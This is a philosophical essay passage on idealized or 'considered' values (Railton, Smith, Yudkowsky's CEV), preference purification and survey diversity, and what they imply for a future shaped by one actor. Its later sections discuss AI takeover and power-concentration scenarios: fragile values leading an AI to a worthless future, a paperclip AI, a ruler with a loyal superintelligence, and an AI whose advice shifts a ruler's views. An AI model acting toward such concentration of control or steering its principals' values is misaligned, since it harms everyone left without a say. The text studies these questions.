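Philosophers have long tried to work out whose wishes should settle a question like Mina's, if not those of Mina as she is now. The best-known accounts are by Roderick Firth (1952), Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986), David Lewis (1989) and Michael Smith (1994). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed another as a goal for a very powerful AI.

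| Account | What it changes about the person | What then counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firth | Adds knowledge of all nonmoral facts and the ability to imagine them vividly, and removes attachments to particular people | What this impartial observer would approve of |
| Brandt | Adds repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts | The desires that survive |
| Railton | Adds full information about herself and her situation, with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination | What the informed self would want the actual self to want |
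| Lewis | Adds the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question | What we would then desire to desire |
| Smith | Adds true beliefs, removes false ones, and makes desires coherent | What all fully rational people would want done in her circumstances |
| Yudkowsky | Adds knowledge, speed of thought, the traits people wish they had, and more time growing up together | The wishes on which humanity would then largely agree |

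Firth wanted to define what is right, so he gave his observer no special concern for particular people. The observer cares no more about Mina's father than about any other old man, so it is not an improved version of Mina. That impartiality may suit a judge, but Mina is partly asking how much her love for her father should count.

Brandt starts from a person's own desires. If a woman's wish to move abroad rested on a rosy picture of life there, and faded as she kept imagining what the first years would be like, it wouldn't count as rational. But some desires go back to early childhood and may persist however much she learns. Brandt accepted that these would count as rational.

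Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual self because the two need different things. For example, the actual Mina could use a neurologist's advice, which a fully informed Mina wouldn't need. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a sick traveler, craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead, because milk is hard to digest. Lewis is concerned instead with desires that people would rather not have. Mina, for example, may be tempted by the salary and wish she weren't.

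Smith's account is the most demanding. He thinks Mina has a reason to stay only if every fully rational person would want her to stay in those circumstances. It wouldn't be enough for her always to reach the same conclusion herself. The other accounts that start from her own desires don't require everyone to agree, so they allow her considered values to differ from other people's.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is really in box B, so anyone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. Most people would simply say that Fred wants box B, because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual one. Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in harder cases:

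- Spread: what the person would want becomes random or unpredictable.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance: the result becomes hard to explain to the person as he is now.

### Why a better-informed self should decide

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why people who hold such theories want to improve the person at all. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a weak battery can make its reading wrong. That couldn't happen if the reading determined the time. In most of these theories, the improved person's attitudes make things valuable for her rather than detecting value that was already there, so it is unclear what the improvements are meant to correct. A commenter quotes Enoch's argument under *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer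 Gwern.

One answer is that information shows people what they are choosing. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. She presumably wants a good marriage, and this wouldn't be one. Learning the facts would help her by her own standards, even if there is no truth about value apart from what people want.

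This answer works well when people are mistaken about their options. It doesn't explain why Mina's informed self should also be calm, empathetic, or consistent. Mina thinks differently about the job on a quiet Sunday than on the night her father falls in the bathroom. Someone might say that the fall distorts her judgment, or that it finally makes her take his illness seriously. She won't find out which is right by learning more about Parkinson's disease, and she may not find out how much freedom is worth giving up for him either.

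### Comparing lives from a single viewpoint

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares two lives has to know what each is like from the inside, and may be able to learn some of this only by living them. Sobel considers two ways one adviser could live both.

If Mina spent twenty years abroad and then lived the life at home, she would remember both lives. But she would live the second as a returned emigrant, so she wouldn't find out what it is like never to have left.

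Alternatively, she could forget the first life before starting the second and recover all her memories at the end. Each life would then feel as it should, but she might rank the two differently at the end of each. Her character when the memories return would also affect how she judges them. A devoted daughter might find the career lonely, while an ambitious engineer might think the years at home were wasted.

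In a related objection, the philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and that no single person could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life she might lead. For example, a person can't be both very shy and very outgoing, so she can't know how a party feels to both kinds of people.

Gwern's outline of the debate collects several replies. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to resolve ties and circular rankings. He thought the ranking could be accurate without being precise, much as people can rank flavors of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser can know enough about a life to judge it without taking the point of view of the person living it. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires an ideal judge who never makes a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet this requirement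 because someone can always invent a case in which a person following the theory lacks a crucial fact.

These replies show that a rough comparison is possible. An adviser who sometimes errs could still tell Mina that either of her options is better than prison. But if the adviser's verdict is what makes one life better for Mina, it is harder to say what would count as an error. Gwern's reply fits more easily with the view that the verdict is evidence about what is good for her, though that view needs a separate account of what makes something good for her. And in a close case, the result could depend on the character the adviser has when judging.

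### An adviser she might not recognize

Suppose Mina's informed self says that neither the job nor her father matters very much, and that Mina should devote her life to cheesecake. When asked why, the informed self says that Mina couldn't understand the reasons. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. By that standard, an informed self who has changed enough may no longer have a claim to speak for Mina.

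Rosati raised this problem too. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, reports her argument that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Rosati also pointed out that people can hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. Mina, for example, might be ruled by guilt and wish to become someone who isn't. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivation, so a theory that starts from a person's motives can include them. This reply helps when the ideal is clear, but it helps less if Mina also wants to become a more devoted daughter.

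Yudkowsky distinguishes wishes by how far they are from the present person. She would readily agree with some once someone explained them. Others would seem obvious to her only after years of education and argument, and some would remain incomprehensible to her. He would let distant selves veto actions much more easily than order them. If our distant selves are likely to value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he writes, that is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill our lives with them.

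That is a sensible precaution for anyone acting on another person's behalf. We can use it to judge how far to trust a strange result, but not whether the result is what Mina really values.

Mina might trust a distant self if she could get there in small steps, approving each one before taking it. But if each step has a 1 percent chance of being one she should have refused, her chance of taking a hundred steps without such a mistake is about 37 percent (0.99^100). A patient who doesn't understand her doctor's reasoning can still see whether she gets better, but Mina has no similar check on an adviser whose conclusions define what is good for her.

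### True preferences in economics

Economists often judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, but people make contradictory choices. Many behavioral economists treat these contradictions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without making them, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to Railton's informed self.

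Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a statistical method. They consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model that allows for distortions in how people treat probabilities and losses, then set the distortions to zero and use the resulting model to choose the treatment. Achen similarly treats a survey answer as a steady attitude plus error.

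In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach imagines a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell's faults in detail, but nobody has described the mental process that would give the inner agent complete and consistent preferences.

In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Mistakes are easier to identify when there is a standard outside anybody's mind. If two companies sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive one, we can call that an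 error by comparing the prices. We have no such standard for how much someone should value a mug or family duty.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle how much health the pleasure is worth, he has no overall preference between cake and fruit. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Similarly, even if Mina made no errors, she might still lean toward whichever value she had last thought about.

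Savage's change of mind about Allais's gambles shows how reflection can produce a consistent preference that may not have been there before. He decided that both of his choices came down to a simpler one: whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found he would keep the money, and he revised one of his earlier choices to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this but point out that his feeling about the simpler choice was only one more inclination. He trusted it more than the others, and somebody else might reasonably have trusted a different one.

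Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. In his example, as *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes it, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets them afterwards. We can say that she would choose fruit if she were rational without describing any process inside her head. The same paper builds on this by defining purified preferences as those of a version of the person whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise as close as possible to her actual attitudes. It acknowledges that several versions could be equally close. Anyone who ranks security above tradition, tradition above freedom, and freedom above security faces this problem.

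Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice that they call regularization. An economist whose model allows each job seeker only one home has to pick one address for someone who has two, but need not claim that it is the person's true home. The doctor may similarly have to simplify the patient's wishes. A researcher who publishes a single ranking of Mina's values could also describe it as a useful simplification, not a discovery about her underlying preferences.

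### The same arguments in two orders

Mina decides to talk to sons and daughters who stayed to look after a parent and are glad they did, and to people who gave up their plans for their families and regret it. Her leaning starts at 0 on a scale from −10 (certain to leave) to +10 (certain to stay). The effect of the order of these conversations depends on how she responds to what she hears.

| How Mina responds | Duty first, then self-direction | Self-direction first, then duty |
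| --- | --- | --- |
| Each conversation always moves her 4 points | 0, +4, 0 | 0, −4, 0 |
| Each moves her halfway to its own end of the scale | 0, +5, −2.5 | 0, −5, +2.5 |
| Each moves her 4 points, but only 2 if it goes against her current leaning | 0, +4, +2 | 0, −4, −2 |

The order makes no difference in the first row. In the other two, it decides which way she leans at the end, but for opposite reasons, and that difference matters if she keeps going.

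If the latest conversation has the most influence, as in the second row, repeating the conversations will make her swing between about +3.3 and −3.3, whichever group she met first. She might settle if she could keep both groups in mind at once, and nothing here suggests that where she settled would depend on the original order.

If she discounts whatever goes against her current leaning, as in the third row, repetition increases the effect of which group she heard first. Suppose she is at +2 and hears both groups again in the opposite order. The people with regrets bring her down to 0, and the contented caregivers then take her up to +4. Each further round moves her two more points toward staying, whichever group speaks first, until she reaches the end of the scale. If she had met the people with regrets first, the same conversations would have made her certain to leave.

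Real people show signs of both patterns. The teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study, who switched sides within a month, seems to have answered based on whatever was most on their mind at the time. In the experiment by Bernard, Maio and Olson, people who had first prepared a defense of equality were harder to persuade against it. Short experiments with two cases or two messages can show that order matters, but they usually can't show whether the effect would fade or grow over years of thought.

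### Three possibilities

The experiments on constructed preferences suggest that people often form their answers while answering, but we can't tell from this alone whether they have considered values. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 has to construct her answer even though 408 was right before she started, while someone naming a new kitten constructs an answer when there was no right name to find. Mina's decision could be like either one.

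Suppose she could reflect for years either alone or with her family, and could meet the two groups in either order. The table gives one example of how each possibility could turn out.

| | Alone, duty first | Alone, self-direction first | With family, duty first | With family, self-direction first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One set of considered values** | Stay two years, then go | Stay two years, then go | Stay two years, then go | Stay two years, then go |
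| **One set for each procedure** | Go | Go | Stay | Stay |
| **Several stopping points** | Stay | Go | Stay | Go |

#### One set of considered values

If Mina would reach the same conclusion through any careful way of thinking, she has considered values and surveys measure them badly. Her answers change today because she has only a few seconds and remembers only some of what matters to her. Giving her more time and reminding her of both sides should bring her answers closer to what she would conclude. She could also simply be wrong, by turning down the job now when all her later reflection would lead her to take it in two years.

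#### One set for each procedure

If thinking alone always leads Mina to go and talking with her family always leads her to stay, her considered values depend on which procedure we choose. Some procedures that sound neutral favor particular values. Someone who prizes self-direction may think Mina should decide by herself, away from anyone who could make her feel guilty. But to someone who prizes family duty, a decision about the family may belong to the family, and thinking alone may already treat her father as an outsider.

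If we let Mina choose the procedure, her conflict between duty and self-direction is likely to make that choice difficult too. She could also choose badly, for instance by listening only to a persuasive friend. Asking which procedure she would choose on reflection raises the same question again, because that reflection also needs a procedure.

Requiring Mina to approve of the procedure afterwards does little to settle which values are her considered ones, because she may approve of whichever procedure she used. She may be grateful that thinking alone freed her from guilt, or that talking with her family saved her from selfishness. A cult could pass the same test, since its members often approve of how they came to believe.

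#### Several stopping points

In the last row of the table, both procedures can lead to either conclusion, depending on the order. Anyone could remove the ambiguity by declaring that duty comes first, but they would need a reason to prefer that order, such as that the other order made Mina overlook something. The last row applies only if no such reason exists.

Whether Mina stayed or left, she might be appalled at the thought of having done the opposite, and she could answer every argument for it. Yet her view would depend on which side she heard first, as if someone had merely talked her into it, even if everyone she spoke to had been honest and well informed.

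The two stopping points might still have a lot in common. Both versions of Mina might insist that her father gets good care and that she doesn't lie to him about her plans. Those would count as her considered values in the ordinary sense, and only whether duty or self-direction matters more to her would remain unsettled. Mina would then have to decide what kind of person to be, because there would be no answer for her to discover. She could decide seriously and for reasons she cares about, although other reasons would have supported the opposite decision equally well.

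Whether reflection leads a person to a single answer can also vary by question. Mina might reject cruelty however she reflects, reach conclusions about religion that depend on whom she reflects with, and settle on either of two views about family duty.

### Why changing answers don't settle it

Mina puts duty first in January and self-direction first in June. That could happen under any of the three possibilities, because in all of them she feels pulled both ways. The possibilities differ only in what would happen if she went on reflecting. If she is 40 percent likely to change her answer between interviews under each possibility, then the change gives us no reason to favor one over the others.

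Stable answers are no better as a guide to whether a person has one set of considered values. If Mina is most influenced by what she heard last, her answers will keep changing, yet she may have a single set of considered values that she would reach by thinking about both sides together. If she instead discounts whatever goes against her leaning, she may give the same answer in every interview for forty years, yet she has two possible stopping points, because she would have given the opposite answer just as steadily if she had met the other group first.

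Unstable answers can still be informative when researchers know why they change. Changes that come only from misreading the question are not evidence about a person's values. But if her answers keep changing after she has learned all the relevant facts, understood both sides and thought for a long time, it becomes more plausible that her reflection could settle on any of several sets of values, or never settle. Ordinary survey respondents have done far less learning and reflection than this.

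A long experiment with arguments in random order would be more useful, especially if it also varied whether people reflected alone or with others. Suppose 60 percent of people who met the contented caregivers first ended up putting duty first, compared with 40 percent of those who met the people with regrets first. The order would then have decided the outcome for at least 20 percent of participants. The experiment could show how often order matters for people like Mina, but not whether it would have mattered for her, because nobody can go through both orders without remembering the first during the second.

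## What survey diversity says about a future shaped by one actor

Large differences between countries' survey answers suggest an inference about a one-actor future. Because peoples value such different things, the thought goes, a future built on one actor's ideals would lose most of what everyone else values. Four things have to be true for the inference to work:

1. The measured gap between peoples is a real difference in their values.
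2. The difference would survive reflection.
3. It concerns what people value for itself, and not just what they value as a means.
4. It still matters when resources are vast.

Suppose that two countries are 2 points apart on how justifiable divorce is. For that gap to matter for a future shaped by one actor, it first has to be real. Translation or fear might explain it, and tests of measurement invariance can't fully rule that out. The gap also has to persist once people in both countries know how divorce affects children and have thought about it. It has to come from something like a belief that marriage is sacred, rather than a worry that divorced women end up poor. Finally, one side has to lose a great deal if the other gets its way, even in a future with enough room for people who reject divorce to have communities of their own.

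If any of these conditions fails, the inference fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Peoples who give identical answers to surveys today might want incompatible things after reflection. A future shaped by one actor's ideals could then lack most of what everyone else values.

### Why surveys may exaggerate disagreement

Some disagreements about acts are disagreements about their consequences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. They would look far apart in the World Values Survey even if they wanted all the same things.

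The largest gap in the surveys, on the importance of God, may also be partly a disagreement about facts, since it depends on whether people think God exists. In the discussion under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, one commenter argues that Catholics would give up their faith on reflection because it is false. A Catholic and someone who cares only about pleasure might then agree. If God does exist, reflection might instead lead people in secular countries to believe in him. Either way, the gap would shrink if reflection settled the question. But someone who has lived by a faith for sixty years may keep many of its values after they stop believing in it.

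Insecurity can also make people's values differ. If Inglehart was right that people who grow up safe and prosperous care less about order and material security, part of the gap between rich and poor countries reflects their circumstances, which an actor with vast resources could change. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that societies' values have shifted in a similar direction with industrialization, but they doubt that this shows people converging through reflection. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that happened to hold them became powerful, because they suited a modern economy, or because countries with similar values find it easier to trade. These causes might not operate in a future where machines do all the work.

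Social pressure can increase or reduce the differences that surveys find. Within a country, it pushes people toward the locally approved answer, which widens the gap between countries that approve of different things. It can also hide disagreement between groups. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A survey would show that they agree with other Americans, but not whether they would have reached that view without the pressure.

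Answers made up on the spot make individuals seem to disagree more than they do, but they explain little of a 2-point gap between national averages unless the questionnaire or the news influenced a whole country in the same way.

For example, factual beliefs might account for 1 point of the 2-point gap on divorce, and poverty and fear for another 0.6. Reflection in safe conditions would then leave a gap of 0.4 points. A survey can't measure the real shares, because it records people's answers but not what led to them.

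### Why surveys may hide disagreement

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them is little evidence of what people want them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will support curing a disease, and so will someone who thinks what matters is people getting what they want. With much better technology, each could pursue the life they consider best, and the two lives would look very different. The first person's ideal might be uniform bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, which could have little value by the second person's standard.

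They also imagine two views, each with a prioritized list of improvements to the world. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Much further down, the lists diverge, and achieving a nearly best possible future by one list rules out achieving one by the other. Survey respondents live in a world where the early improvements on both lists are still unfinished.

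Another reason for doubt is that people have reflected very little so far. If two people walk from the same spot in directions that differ by 10 degrees, they will be 1.7 metres apart after 10 metres and 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, a survey taken now could find almost no difference between people whose values would be far apart after much more reflection.

This comparison holds only if nothing draws the walkers together. Walkers who start on opposite slopes of a valley could still meet at the bottom. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that something about the world could lead different minds to the same values, for instance if the arguments for one moral view were much stronger than those for its rivals. But they see obstacles to convergence whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, most people may find the truth alien, and those who learn it may not care enough to act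 on it. If there aren't, people will choose their own ways of idealising their values, and there is little reason to expect these to produce the same result.

In that case, they argue, ethics has many "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. Two people who conclude that only happiness matters, and that more of it is always better, still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce those experiences most efficiently. People who also value knowledge, beauty or fairness have to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. People who started from different intuitions would be very unlikely to agree on all of these answers.

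How much value a single disagreement removes depends on how the parts of a good future combine. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) includes a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose an actor provides everything another person wants in nine respects, but only a tenth of what she wants in one more. She gets 10 percent of the best possible future if value is the product of the ten, and 91 percent if it is their average. Multiplying makes sense when one failure removes the value of everything else, as when a society is rich and free but nobody in it is conscious. It makes less sense for a disagreement about how much art there should be.

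### Small differences and unlimited power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether people could trust one another with complete control over the future. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that an AI could produce a worthless future if its goals left out just one part of what humans value. For instance, an AI with no dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever, and one with no concern for reality might put everyone in a pleasant simulation.

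Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would approve of such futures. If they still approved after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would ruin the future about as badly as an AI that turned the universe into paperclips, a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal.

The argument depends on the claim that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices but favor very different outcomes when someone searches very hard for the best one. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines near San Francisco. The lines share a route as far as West Oakland, but then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People who want to maximize happiness and people who want to minimize suffering may both give to charity today. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second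 might prefer it empty.

Imperfect agreement alone doesn't lead to this result. Suppose two people's ratings of all possible futures follow bell curves and correlate at .9, and the correlation is just as strong among extreme futures. If one of them picks a future 5 standard deviations above average by his values, it will typically be 4.5 above average by the other's. If the best she could have found was 5 above average by her values, she loses only a tenth of the possible improvement. For her to lose nearly all of it, the correlation has to disappear among extreme futures, so that his favorite is no better for her than one picked at random.

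Carlsmith says the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation would break down. He also cites an objection by the researcher Katja Grace. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, but computers trained to imitate faces don't usually leave off the nose. Human values might likewise differ in emphasis more often than they lack a whole part.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should distrust even their own future selves, since a book or a love affair might change them slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would create a far better future than the paperclip AI would. But he calls the idea that people would agree on reflection a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. He adds that societies have relied partly on a balance of power, so people haven't had to find out what their neighbors would do as dictators.

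### Could a dictator converge on the good?

MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people think that even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future. Some of these people doubt that there are moral facts.

Soares guesses that a future based on his own extrapolated values would differ little, if at all, from one based on humanity's. He cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future, so on reflection he might hand the decision to everyone. Such an actor could have very unusual tastes without imposing them. The argument doesn't apply to an actor who doesn't care what others want. A critic of *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* also objects that there is no neutral procedure to hand the decision to.

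*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 forum post about Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), is optimistic even about dictators. It argues that dictators do many terrible things to keep power, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow wouldn't need to do them. Putin presumably has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty like most people's. He might want to torture his enemies forever, but he would have to create vast numbers of new victims for this to outweigh the good in a whole universe. The post doesn't assume that there are moral facts, and it allows that people's values might diverge radically.

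One commenter replies that some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake. A zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell might also come to see their punishment as just in itself, and keep wanting it after losing his faith. Or a selfish ruler might keep only a small court and leave the rest of the universe unused, so his cruelty could be on the same scale as any good he did. The post's author answers that most people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

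Seth Herd goes further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one person has secure control of a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that most people feel more empathy than sadism, and that a ruler with nothing to fear and an honest adviser would become kinder over decades or centuries. Herd expects most people to end up wanting freedom and well-being for everyone, and plenty of resources for their own projects. He stresses that he is very uncertain, and his percentages are personal judgments.

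Herd and another forum user also debated the risks of AI that takes orders from only a few people. Under their joint post, a commenter objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because hardship or discontent forces them to, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never ask for a challenge. A three-year-old with the same power, who matured only if he asked to, probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself. The AI's advice would also influence the result. If it pointed out contradictions in the ruler's views, he could end up with quite different views than if it truthfully told him he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism.

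Kindness may even be something like an acquired taste, as one commenter suggests under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to the post about Putin. People who learn to like beer are glad they did, but those who never try it don't miss it. Similarly, a ruler might be content whether or not he ever learned to care about strangers.

Great wealth might make an actor more generous, because each extra luxury adds less to his life. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to have some effect, but they note that selfish wishes needn't run out, since a person might want more galaxies than his rival however many he already has. They also estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year. By their estimate, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6 percent of that income.

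The two sides partly answer different questions. The post about Putin compares his rule with an empty universe or one run on inhuman values, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future with the best one possible. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says a future could have only a tiny fraction of the best possible value and still be wildly better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. A future shaped by one actor might therefore lose most of what others could have had, yet still be one they would be happy to live in.

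### A toy model of the gap

A simple equation separates the difference that a survey measures from the difference people would have after reflection:

considered gap = b × measured gap + d

Here b is the share of the measured gap that would remain after reflection, and d is the difference that would arise during reflection. The table shows four possible cases, with gaps in points on a ten-point scale.

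| Measured gap | b | d | Considered gap | How the survey compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | Five times too large |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shows a disagreement that reflection would end |
| 0 | any value | 5 | 5 | Misses the whole disagreement |

On the divorce question, b would be 1 if the two peoples differed only in how sacred they thought marriage was, and no facts or arguments could change this. It would be 0.2 if most of the gap came from poverty and mistaken beliefs, and 0 if all of it did. The survey results would be the same in all three cases. Researchers could measure the 2-point gap more accurately by interviewing more people or improving the translation, but they would learn nothing about b. If b is 0.2, a standard error of 0.12 points in the measured gap adds only 0.024 points of error to the considered gap. If b could be anywhere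 from 0 to 1, the considered gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points.

Two peoples might rate kindness equally in a survey, but after reflection one might extend it to every being that can feel, including conscious computer programs, and the other only to humans. The survey could accurately measure their agreement about kindness today without showing that they would later disagree about who deserves it.

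Researchers can estimate b and d only by asking people again after they have reflected, and a single comparison isn't enough. After the deliberative poll in Dallas, the average gap between the parties was 3.0 points, down from 3.9. This fits a b of 0.77 with a d of 0, but also a b of 0.5 with a d of 1.05. To tell these apart, researchers would need to include questions on which the groups initially agree. If reflection opens a 1-point gap on such a question, d is 1. If it also narrows a 4-point gap on another question to 3 points, b is 0.5, assuming both questions have the same b and d.

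The dispute about convergence concerns both b and d. If good arguments would lead everyone to the same values, both are close to zero and today's gaps in values would disappear. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about free parameters, d may be so large that today's gaps are a small part of the eventual disagreement. Surveys are most informative between these extremes, when people's considered values stay fairly close to their current ones.

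### Choices that surveys barely ask about

An actor with the resources of many galaxies would have to decide how many beings should exist, what kinds, and which experiences they should have. The World Values Survey asks about divorce, taxes and free speech. One of Schwartz's portraits describes someone who wants justice even for strangers, but none describes someone who thinks it would be good to create a trillion happy people.

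In the discussion under *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, its author makes a similar distinction, saying that for the distant future, our preferences about which populations exist matter more than our views about which behavior is righteous. The essay suggests that some disagreements about these preferences would probably never go away. Some people might conclude that life always involves too much suffering and should not exist anywhere, while others think its joys outweigh its sorrows and want as many flourishing lives as possible.

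Two women could hold these opposite views, one wanting to leave the universe empty and the other to fill it, and still give identical answers to all 21 portraits because both care deeply about other people's welfare. By contrast, two men might answer 1 and 10 on divorce and both be content with a future in which each could live under the marriage laws he believes in.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise another such choice when they ask whether it would be wrong to design digital minds that enjoy being servants and never complain. Moorhouse also contrasts people who want the future to remain recognizably human with people who would welcome successors whose values differ radically from ours.

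Survey researchers could ask about these matters, but many people have no views on them yet, so many of the answers would be nonattitudes or constructed preferences. People who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 may also value a million new lives about as much as a trillion.

Asking people how many children they want wouldn't solve the problem either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. If total happiness is what matters, smaller families have arguably been an enormous loss. But a couple who want two children are probably thinking about their own lives, not taking a position on how many people there should be.

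### A person instead of a national average

A country's average values would be a weak guide to the basic values of an actor from that country who shaped the future, because the actor would be a person or a small group, and most of the variation in basic values lies within countries. If a tenth of it lies between countries, two people from the same country typically differ about 95 percent (√0.9) as much as two people from anywhere in the world. Someone who learned that the actor was a compatriot could therefore expect the difference between their values to be only about 5 percent smaller. Nationality would be more informative about religion and sexual morality.

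The actor also wouldn't be a random citizen. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that we should expect someone who has seized power to have much worse values than average. The post about Putin accepts some of this but says that reaching the top selects mostly for competence. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the risk of getting such a ruler is about 10 percent because they seek power. If both guesses are right, these people are about eleven times as likely as others to end up in control.

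Another commenter doubts that sadists have such an advantage. Baseball players have to run, but loving to run doesn't make someone a champion and may lead him to another sport. Likewise, a person may have to hurt rivals to gain power, but someone who enjoys hurting them may waste effort on it and get a bad reputation. Indifference to other people's losses seems more likely to help than sadism.

A national survey can't show who would gain power. A country where most people put kindness first could still have a ruler from its least kind 1 percent. The ruler's own answers would be more useful, but people who want power have good reason to give answers that make them look good.

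Extreme views would matter less if a small group were in charge instead of one person. The average of nine randomly chosen people's values would typically be a third as far from the population's average as one random person's values. Herd similarly thinks that averaging a few rulers' wishes would remove most of the risk from truly horrible values. The benefit would be smaller if the group's members had chosen one another for their similar views.

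### How compromise would change the stakes

If several actors had power, they could settle a disagreement without one of them getting everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world where most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

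The table shows how much a deal could achieve if there were a million galaxies. It assumes that an actor who decides alone gives the other side nothing. Each entry shows what each side gets, as a share of the best future by its own values.

| The two sides | The first decides alone | The second decides alone | They make a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first needs one galaxy, the second wants as many as possible | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 100% and 99.9999% |
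| Both want as many as possible, for incompatible uses | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 50% and 50% |

When one side needs so little, a sole ruler could easily give it to them, but nothing would oblige him to. When both sides want as much as possible, a deal gives each far less of what it wants, unless the same resources can serve both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could perhaps create beings both blissful and wise.

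In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't worship both gods in a single act, so each could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with the other. A values survey would show Annie and Bob as nearly identical and Claudia as very different. The distance between people's answers is therefore a poor guide to how much they would lose if one of them decided everything.

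Compromise doesn't guarantee that people keep most of what they value. If a hundred equally powerful groups all wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible uses, an equal split would give each group only 1 percent of what it could have had alone.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even if actors carried out only a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good, especially on views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Herd worries more about war. He argues that if many people controlled AIs that could invent new weapons, the most vicious might strike first, so he thinks a single ruler could be less dangerous.

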